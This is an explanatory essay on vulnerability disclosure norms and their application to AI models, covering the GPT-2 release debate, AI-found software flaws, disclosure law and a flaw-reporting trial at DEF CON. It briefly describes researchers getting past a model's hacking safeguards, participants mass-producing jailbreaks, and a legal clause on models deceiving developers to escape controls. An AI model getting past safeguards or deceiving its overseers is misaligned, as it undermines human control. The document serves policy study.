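OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model resembled a security embargo, but the weakness was people's willingness to believe what they read, and there was no vendor to warn privately or patch to wait for. When OpenAI released the full model, it noted that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), which made the company more inclined to release it. OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95 percent of the model's text, but did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

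OpenAI's critics borrowed from security too. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) was sympathetic to both sides. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists, and Howard did not want AI researchers to surprise the public with the equivalent. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build a model like GPT-2, including the foreign governments he worried about most. He saw only one practical defence, which was to use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation, and he thought they would work better if many people had them. He also thought that without access, the public would find it hard to understand what the models could do. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

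A University of Washington team had fewer doubts and released Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news. Team member Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that security researchers study the attacks an adversary might use, and that disinformation researchers needed to do the same. The largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could easily afford a bigger one.

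The team published its code and smaller models, and at first shared the largest model only with researchers who applied. Zellers admitted that his team had made up these rules on its own and that another team might choose different ones, and he wanted the field to agree on norms.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went further and released their own full-sized copy of GPT-2. They had no experience with language models and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. *OpenGPT-2* argued that many others could do the same, so OpenAI's delay achieved little. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a vulnerability.

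The students showed that copying GPT-2 was cheap, but they had adapted Grover's code. An attacker could have done the same only because the Grover team had published that code. Shevlane and Dafoe had this kind of case in mind when they refused to count other people's publications as a reason to publish. By August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-sized version. That restraint lasted six months, until one group disagreed and released its model.

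Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a slightly larger model, he accepted that they posed dangers and argued that this was a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where defenders need access to the tools they guard against.

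Both sides could cite computer security as a precedent because people in security had never fully agreed about disclosure. OpenAI took the idea of delaying release from coordinated disclosure, while its critics took their arguments from full disclosure. Neither side's argument included a patch, which both camps in security had always assumed there would be.

### What became of the feared misuse

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused by November 2019. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but nobody had caught extremists doing so.

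Propagandists eventually adopted language models. According to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), researchers first predicted that influence campaigns would use them and later documented this at scale. The evidence from the campaign it examines includes prompts that the propagandists accidentally left in their articles. They most likely used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download, so no company could have cut off their access.

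In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned a group of accounts promoting a self-described "expert community". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* described accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts for invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and code that automated the accounts' logins.

It is less clear that this has changed many minds. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) recounts an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 43.5 percent of people who read propaganda by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, agreed with its claim, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group. But the experimenters gave people the text to read, while a real propagandist has to find an audience first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the accounts that posted the material probably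 mattered more than the use of AI to write it. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion and can see only what people do with its own products.

OpenAI correctly predicted in 2019 what people would try to do, but most of it happened years later with better models. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months can't have prevented much of it. Within months, Grover and Salesforce's model were easier to steer than GPT-2, so some critics were also wrong to take comfort in GPT-2's text being, as they thought, too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a line of work by what it is likely to lead to.

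Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, drew a more cautious policy lesson. According to Willison (2024), he warned against using imagined future risks to justify action now, but still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do.

### Finding software vulnerabilities

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the 2019 dispute with Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. This time there was evidence of danger, since the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

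Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is weakest here. The flaws are in software, so maintainers can patch them. Knowing the attack also gives defenders almost exactly what they need, since a maintainer who runs the model on a program finds the flaws an attacker would have found. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, thinks AI also lets maintainers understand reports, write patches and release them much faster.

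The attackers' side looks worse, because a model that searches for flaws helps people who could never have found one themselves, just as a ready-made tool does. If a company released such a model to everyone on the same day, attackers could use its discoveries before maintainers had written patches, and users would then need time to install the patches. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that in December 2025, attackers used a published proof of concept for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

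All this supports giving defenders a head start, as coordinated disclosure already does, but not permanent secrecy. Once maintainers have fixed the flaws a model can find, that model is much less useful to attackers, at least against up-to-date software.

The best argument for openness is also strong here. If only a few people can use the model, everyone else has to trust them to look at the right programs. The maintainer of a small but important library may not get access, and a criminal with a similar model can attack the library before access is widened. Restricting access to chosen defenders helps with this only to the extent that the right defenders are chosen.

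Outside critics can't easily check a company's claim to have found thousands of flaws. But once a maintainer releases a patch and an advisory for a flaw, other people can see whether it was real and how serious it was.

### Cloning voices

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed impersonation by synthetic speech among the threats they expected. The next year, criminals faked a chief executive's voice in a phone call to the executive's company. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the case as an example of a weakness that nobody can simply patch, because people have always recognised one another by voice and the habit is useful.

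The criminals evidently did not need to wait for further research, and a gang that already has a voice cloner gains very little from publication. But publication could still help petty fraudsters a lot, particularly if the research were released as an easy-to-use program that needed only a short recording.

To guard against voice impersonation, a company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they transfer any money, and a bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. These rules slow down every legitimate call. An organisation can impose them centrally, but nobody can impose them on families, and a person who hears a frightened relative asking for money may not stop to call back.

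Automatic detection can flag far more honest calls than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a fake voice and that a detector is right 99 percent of the time for both real and fake voices. Out of a million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 9,999 honest calls, so about 100 people would face suspicion for each fraud it caught. Somebody would also have to allow the detector to monitor everybody's conversations.

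Openness helps defenders somewhat, because people who build detectors need examples of what current voice cloners produce. A laboratory can supply recordings without releasing the cloner, but researchers who can't run it have to accept the laboratory's choice of examples. The public mostly needs to know that a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling, and a convincing demonstration teaches this as well as a free download of the cloner would.

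Voice cloning therefore falls between the other two cases. Shevlane and Dafoe are right that there is no patch, but companies can remove much of the danger by changing a few procedures. The case for secrecy also weakens as cloning tools spread, because secrecy can only stop attackers who don't already have them.

### Helping with biological weapons

A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen does badly on almost every factor. Expertise is concentrated among scientists, most of whom don't want to hurt anyone. The model would most help people who do want to hurt others and have some relevant skill, but not enough to make a pathogen alone.

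AI may also widen the Goldilocks zone. Someone who gets stuck on a published paper has to find an expert or give up, but a model can explain the difficult passage and answer questions. Shevlane and Dafoe treated the ability to apply research as something an attacker already has, but a good enough model can supply part of it.

A model can't supply materials, equipment or practised hands, so a person with perfect instructions for making a pathogen might still fail. Only experiments, not a theory of disclosure, can show how much a particular model adds to what that person could learn elsewhere. But if it adds a lot, defenders can do very little in response, because they can't patch a human body the way they patch software. Health authorities could do much of their preparation, such as watching for outbreaks and storing protective equipment, without knowing how to make the pathogen.

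Swire's account of why secrets fail in computing also gives less reason for openness about pathogens. A hacker can try an attack a thousand times in an evening, but experiments with pathogens are slow, expensive and potentially fatal to the person doing them, so an attacker has fewer chances to discover what others have withheld.

Secrecy does hinder defenders. Scientists who know which changes would make a virus more dangerous could watch for those changes in nature or start work on a treatment. But these scientists are few compared with the people who download a popular model, so a laboratory or government can inform them privately. In computer security, far too many administrators needed exploit code to test their own servers for anyone to share it with them privately.

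The need for outsiders to check a company's claims is harder to dismiss. A company may call its model dangerous to get attention, as many researchers suspected OpenAI of doing in 2019, or call it safe in order to sell it. Nobody should have to take either claim on trust. But an independent specialist with access to the model can test both claims and publish a judgment without publishing instructions for causing harm. The need for scrutiny is therefore a reason to give some outsiders access, but a poor reason to release the model to everyone.

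## The case that law and public money held the norms up

A third view is that computer security never really governed itself, although people who want AI researchers to learn from the field, and many who don't, assume that it did. No licensing board told Dan Kaminsky what he could publish, but American law determined which research could get a finder taken to court, and American taxpayers funded the coordinator that Kaminsky relied on. Governments have since ordered many companies to do things that finders once had to ask for. On this view, law and public money did much to make the norms work, even though the field had no governing body.

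### What a finder could be sued for

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. A jury convicted Robert Morris under it in 1990 for the worm that led to the founding of CERT/CC. The Act has no general exception for good intentions, so a researcher who tests a company's live website without permission may be breaking the law, even if they report everything they find. Looking for flaws in a mail program on their own computer carries little risk under the Act.

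Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, researchers could face legal trouble even for defeating the encryption on a device they had bought. Section 1201 of the act bans breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, and copyright covers most software. Congress included an exception for security testing, but many researchers thought it too narrow to rely on.

In July 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic across the internet. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used. Lynn worked for ISS, the security firm whose handling of the Apache flaw had drawn criticism three years earlier. ISS withdrew its support for the talk, and people working for Cisco tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies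 sued him, relying on copyright, trade secrets and contract rather than computer-crime law, and he quickly settled, agreeing not to discuss the material again.

In August 2008, four days after Kaminsky explained his DNS flaw in Las Vegas, three MIT students were due to speak at DEF CON, another conference there, about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's public transport. The transport authority sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal judge barred the students from sharing what they had found. But the conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority's court filing made more of their work public. Ten days later, after the conference was over, another judge let the order end because he doubted that the Act covered speaking to an audience. Even without a court ruling, the students would have been at fault under most disclosure policies for giving the authority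 little time to respond.

Lawsuits like these also weaken disclosure deadlines. In the toy model of patching described earlier, patching on day 90 instead of day 180 cost the vendor an extra 22.5. Suppose that publication without a patch would cost it 40. If the vendor is sure that the finder will publish, it will patch by day 90. But if a lawyer's letter scares the finder enough to cut the chance of publication to 50%, the expected cost of publication falls to 20 and the vendor does better to wait.

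Finders gained protection slowly. Some companies added a safe harbour to their disclosure policies, which is a promise, by a company or in law, not to pursue researchers who act in good faith within stated rules. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can suspend the copyright ban for particular uses, exempted good-faith security research, but these exemptions last only three years. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io, listed 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions to renew or expand the research exemption for 2027 to 2030.

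In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers only research designed to avoid harm, and it doesn't protect people who look for flaws in order to extort the owners. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

Prosecutors may soon have to apply the 2022 policy on good-faith research to AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention good-faith research, so a researcher who uses an AI model to test somebody else's website still depends on the 2022 policy for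 protection from prosecution.

The law clearly shaped what finders dared to do. It may have pushed some of them towards reporting privately and away from testing live systems, which would have helped the norms. But the norms depended on people like Lynn and the students, and the safe harbours mostly repaired damage that earlier laws had done. They also arrived late, as Project Zero had already been enforcing its deadlines for eight years by 2022.

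### Who paid for the coordinator and the catalogue

Public money supported the disclosure system from the beginning. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up CERT/CC, and the federal government pays MITRE under contract to run the CVE catalogue. Such a catalogue is hard to fund privately because anyone can use a CVE number without paying, and the numbers would be much less useful if only subscribers could look them up.

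The programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned its board that the contract was about to expire. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), existing entries would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April. Barsoum expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure.

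The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that funds the CVE programme, extended MITRE's contract late on the night before it was due to lapse, Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months. CISA would not say what would happen after the extension.

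Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reported that some board members had announced a non-profit ready to take over the catalogue. Its ability to do so has not been tested. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the programme appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget.

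Some people in Washington want a firmer guarantee for the programme, by writing CISA's role into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026: *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). *Policy Pulse* adds that the amendment would create a 15-member board to set the programme's policy. By August officials were warning against rules so rigid that the programme couldn't adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026: *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September CISA called the catalogue an "essential public good" in a plan to improve its quality, but the plan sets no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

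The scare is good evidence that the field depends on the state for shared infrastructure, but weaker evidence that the norms do. If the catalogue had stopped, a finder could still have emailed a vendor, set a deadline and published an advisory, though others would have found it harder to tell which flaw it described. Private organisations also do much of the cataloguing. Cattell and colleagues explain that MITRE settles disputes and authorises outside bodies to issue numbers for flaws in their own software. The Apache Software Foundation, for instance, handles flaws in its own projects.

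CISA has recently moved from paying for coordination to running it. Since 2020, finders and vendors had handled reports through VINCE, an online system sponsored by CISA and hosted by CERT/CC. On 17 September 2026 the agency replaced it with VINCE-NT, which CISA hosts and manages itself, as SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reported. The change may matter little to finders in the United States. Finders abroad who were willing to send an unpatched flaw to CERT/CC, which is based at a university, may be less willing to send it to the US government, which also employs people to break into computers.

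### From custom to duty

In September 2020 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. Each agency had to say which systems outsiders could test and how to report a flaw, and promise not to recommend legal action against people who followed the rules in good faith. CISA could require these agencies to respond to reports, which rain forest puppy could only ask vendors to do.

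Other rules apply to private companies. Cattell and colleagues list disclosure requirements for many federal IT contractors and Food and Drug Administration guidance for medical device makers. They also cite Europe's NIS 2 directive, which covers operators of critical infrastructure.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest, because it covers most products with digital components sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and provide security updates for as long as they support the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even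 makers of cheap unbranded cameras may comply to keep their access to the European market.

While the EU was debating the law, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched flaws would tempt spies, including those of the governments holding it. The drafters limited this danger by making the law cover only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each flaw before the government does.

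Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, whether or not attackers are exploiting them. People who find flaws may not publish them before a patch is ready unless the vendor and the ministry agree, and may not publish tools made for exploiting them. They also may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's vendor. Scott Culp of Microsoft had asked for several of these restrictions in 2001, though he did not propose reporting flaws to a ministry first.

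Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that a great many programs use. He reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. This followed the norms of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

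Microsoft argued in 2022 that the Chinese rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by China-based hackers using previously unknown flaws. Its evidence was circumstantial, since the company could see the attacks but not where the attackers had learned of the flaws. Still, a government that receives reports before a patch is released has an obvious incentive to use them in attacks, and a finder who is forbidden to publish has no way to hurry the vendor.

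Governments have also tried to make people install patches, which finders could never do. Under a 2021 directive, CISA gave federal agencies fixed dates for patching flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. *Policy Pulse* reports that a new directive in June 2026 replaced the fixed dates with a risk score based on how exposed the system is, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. The new directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so a similar rule today would not cover most of the owners who left open the holes that SATAN scanned for in 1996.

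### Flaws that nobody reports

A finder who wants money can sell a vulnerability to a broker instead of going to the vendor or the Zero Day Initiative. Brokers resell vulnerabilities to governments, which use them for spying and police work. The broker Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and by 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million for an attack on Android phones. The buyer wants the flaw to stay unpatched, since a patch would make the purchase worthless.

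The field's informal penalties can't deter a finder who sells a flaw to a broker and keeps quiet, because nobody else knows there is anything to criticise. Matasano could be embarrassed in front of its peers because everyone saw what it had posted. Even if a finder's colleagues know about a sale, the finder may lose little, because some of those colleagues work for the same customers.

Governments also find flaws themselves. The US National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Thieves stole the exploit, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. In May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to patch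 instead of two months.

That November, the White House published rules for deciding which flaws agencies should report and which they may keep. Officials weigh the danger a flaw poses to American users against its value for intelligence. Outsiders cannot check these decisions because the flaws that agencies keep are secret.

This trade is a large gap in self-governance, but it is also a problem for the view that governments held the norms up, because the US government was paying CERT/CC to get flaws fixed while other parts of it were paying to keep flaws open. Governments have restricted some of the trade. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added tools related to "intrusion software" to its control list. Researchers complained that the broad wording might require them to get a licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor, and in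 2017 the group added an exception for vulnerability disclosure.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director for AI-assisted vulnerability work. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026.

Gold Eagle is meant to divide up the scanning among companies with powerful AI models, so that they don't all scan the same popular programs and leave less popular ones unchecked. It is also meant to check that reported flaws are real, remove duplicates, and decide which patches matter most. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it focuses particularly on open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers say AI-generated reports are overwhelming them.

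Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. A central list of serious unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The NSA, which has kept flaws for its own use, also helped to form Gold Eagle.

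*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Without waiting for Gold Eagle, the Linux Foundation had set up a scheme called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard had launched another, Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.

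However, private companies can't grant themselves the legal protection that Gold Eagle relies on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims when they share information about threats. Mondaq warned participants that the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 and advised them to look for other protection, such as contracts, in case Congress did not renew it. This was the second time in eighteen months that part of the disclosure system depended on a federal renewal.

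Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, wants governments to do much more. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of her article, in which she blames decades of software makers rushing products to market and argues that disclosure can no longer be "a reactive or fragmented process". She calls for a coordinated national and international effort at large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair.

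The order Trump signed a day after Schneier's post provides the coordination she wanted but not much of the investment. It directs officials to find out whether existing grant programmes have money for AI vulnerability detection, and makes everything subject to available funds. Maintainers who already receive more reports than they can handle need help with repairs at least as much as a better-organised queue.

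### The June 2026 export-control order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected defenders could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

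The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive to Anthropic the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, and says a US official confirmed the directive. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the episode publicly when the restrictions ended.

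The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, had found the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its side in comparable detail.

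Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

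The executive order signed ten days before the shutdown had set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and specified that nothing in that scheme authorised compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department showed that it could withdraw a model even though there was no licence to revoke. No official ever had this kind of power over vulnerability research. A judge could silence three students in 2008, but the audience already had their slides, whereas Anthropic still held its models' weights and could turn the models off in an evening.

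The episode was a worse way to handle a reported flaw than coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's policy in 2000 gave a vendor a detailed report, 45 days and a known set of exceptions. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no set period to make a repair first. The government may have had reason to hurry, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a bypass that really gave all of them Mythos's abilities could do a lot of damage in 45 days. But companies will be less willing to invite reports about a model's safeguards if they expect such a report to get the model shut down. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

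### What AI developers must report

Some statutes already require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table compares the main duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Duty applies from | August 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
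| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise reporting deadlines. A company that follows it has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

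New York's general deadline is a fifth as long as California's, though California is stricter in an emergency. The two periods may also start at different times, one when a developer discovers something odd and the other when it determines that this was an incident, which could be a week later.

These laws resemble accident reporting more than vulnerability disclosure. Most of the incidents they cover involve harm that has already happened, although California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports go to officials, and none of the three laws sets a date by which the public must learn the details. If a user finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards and tells the developer before anyone gets hurt, these laws usually won't help the user get it fixed. Protection for people who test models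 is also a separate matter.

### Custom came first

The best reply is that the norms came before the government mandates. By 2004 the main disclosure policies already agreed on telling the vendor first. CISA's order to federal agencies came 16 years later, and the European duties came after that. The officials who wrote them could copy procedures that finders, vendors and ISO's committees had already tested. CISA, the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were still spreading the custom in July 2026, when they published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026). Much of the pressure that changed vendors' behaviour also came from people without public funding, such as those who posted on Bugtraq.

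The record of how the norms began therefore favours self-governance. Legislators did not invent the private report or the 90-day deadline, and for a long time American law made both riskier to use. China's rules show that a later law can also take away a finder's main source of leverage.

The claim about public money is harder to answer. CERT/CC has had federal support since 1988, so nobody has seen how the norms would have developed without a publicly funded coordinator. Project Zero could report a flaw in one company's product without CERT/CC's help, but Kaminsky had to reach dozens of companies at once and used CERT/CC's contacts to do it. Google or Microsoft could easily have funded a coordinator, but their competitors might not have trusted it with information about their own unpatched flaws.

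Law has its clearest advantage over norms with companies that reputational pressure never affected. People who find vulnerabilities tried for thirty years to embarrass the makers of cheap devices into supporting their products, and failed. If those makers start releasing patches after December 2027, when the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies, it will be hard to attribute the change to disclosure norms.

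## Can a flaw in an AI model be reported and fixed like a software bug?

Disclosure norms should carry over most easily when an outsider finds something wrong with a company's own AI model, since the company can change it. Suppose a customer suspects that a developer's financial chatbot gives one group of people worse advice about loans. The problem involves no security breach, and she only wants the developer to look into it.

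In computer security, a researcher who reports a flaw assumes that she and the vendor agree on what counts as a flaw and that the vendor can reproduce it. She also assumes that they know which version has the flaw and which company is responsible, and that a patch will remove it.

### What counts as a fault

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The loan chatbot leaks no secrets, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays online, so by this definition the customer has not found a vulnerability. She may still have found an AI flaw, which only has to break a stated or implied policy.

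Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined for the model. If the developer has promised equally good advice to everyone, the customer can hold it to that promise. If it has promised nothing about fairness, she has to appeal to an implied policy, based on what most people would assume, that a financial adviser doesn't discriminate. The developer can dispute an implied policy much more easily than an explicit promise.

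Whether a model's behavior is a flaw often depends on what the model is used for, a problem security researchers rarely have. A mail program that lets strangers read your mail is faulty regardless of its documentation. But a model that writes insults is faulty as a bank's assistant and useful to someone who needs examples to train an abuse filter. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation, with an early model from the French company Mistral, which had sparse documentation because other developers were meant to build on it. When flaws are judged against a model's documentation, a developer can reduce the number that people can report by promising less.

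### Why one bad answer proves little

Suppose the chatbot gives a bad answer to 5 percent of loan questions, whoever asks. Someone who asks 20 questions as a member of group B has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), the same as someone who asks as a member of group A. A screenshot of that answer shows only that the chatbot makes mistakes, which the developer already knew.

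To show unequal treatment, the customer has to compare rates. She could draw loan questions at random from a large pool, ask some as a member of group A and others as a member of group B, and have people mark the answers without knowing which group each was for. If she asks *n* questions for each group and the rates of bad answers are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the standard error of the difference between them is

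√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*)

and the true difference probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. With made-up results:

| Questions per group | Bad answers, group A | Bad answers, group B | Measured difference | Likely range of the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 4 points | −3 to 11 points |
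| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 4 points | 1.8 to 6.2 points |

If a chatbot appears to treat two groups differently, the difference might be due to chance in a test of 100 questions per group, but chance is unlikely to explain the same difference across 1,000. The developer can then repeat the test with fresh questions. The individual answers will vary, but the rates should be similar, so a model's randomness doesn't by itself prevent anyone from reproducing a flaw.

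Rates can also mislead. A reporter with a grudge could ask thousands of questions and submit only the worst answers. An honest reporter who compares 20 pairs of groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one difference that is due only to chance. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias may itself be biased, and that outsiders can't always tell.

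How much evidence a report needs also depends on the behaviour. Cattell and colleagues point out that a spam filter that misses thousands of emails may need only a routine update, whereas an easy method for getting any email past it deserves attention. A developer may consider some outputs unacceptable even if they occur only once.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, around these difficulties. The developer would first publish an extended model card, which describes what the system is for and how well it works, with as many measurable claims as possible. In one of their examples, a malware detector's developer promises a false alarm rate of 0.001. The chatbot's developer might promise that rates of bad loan advice for any two groups will differ by no more than one percentage point. The customer's larger test would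 be good evidence that the developer had broken this promise, but her smaller one would not.

The card would also set the system's scope, mainly by listing known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. Reports of those problems would not count. To stop developers from leaving out awkward uses, Cattell and colleagues add a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for something, that use comes into scope even if the card doesn't list it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

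If an AI developer rejected a report of a flaw, the person who reported it could appeal to an independent panel. When a software company rejects a report, the finder can publish it and let other people reproduce the flaw. But when a dispute about an AI model is over statistics, the public often can't tell who is right, especially if the best data is confidential. The panel could examine the developer's private data and rule on the dispute without releasing the data.

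Software would also check each report by rerunning the reporter's examples. It would keep rerunning them on later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

### The trial at DEF CON

The organisers tried out the proposal at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a second model that screened its conversations for harmful content. Participants had to show that the system did not meet the claims on its model card, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

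The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had given one example of a kind of failure the judges already knew about, without showing that it was systematic. This frustrated some participants, because one working example is usually enough in computer security. The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants responded with a large number of jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because they could mass-produce them. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer disliked both the original rule and the change, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

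The trial gives some support to automated checking. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide cases where the model had behaved well, and spot checks caught several reports whose data contradicted their claims. But participants had no tool for marking answers as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues considered such a tool the most valuable addition. The customer's loan study would depend on such marking.

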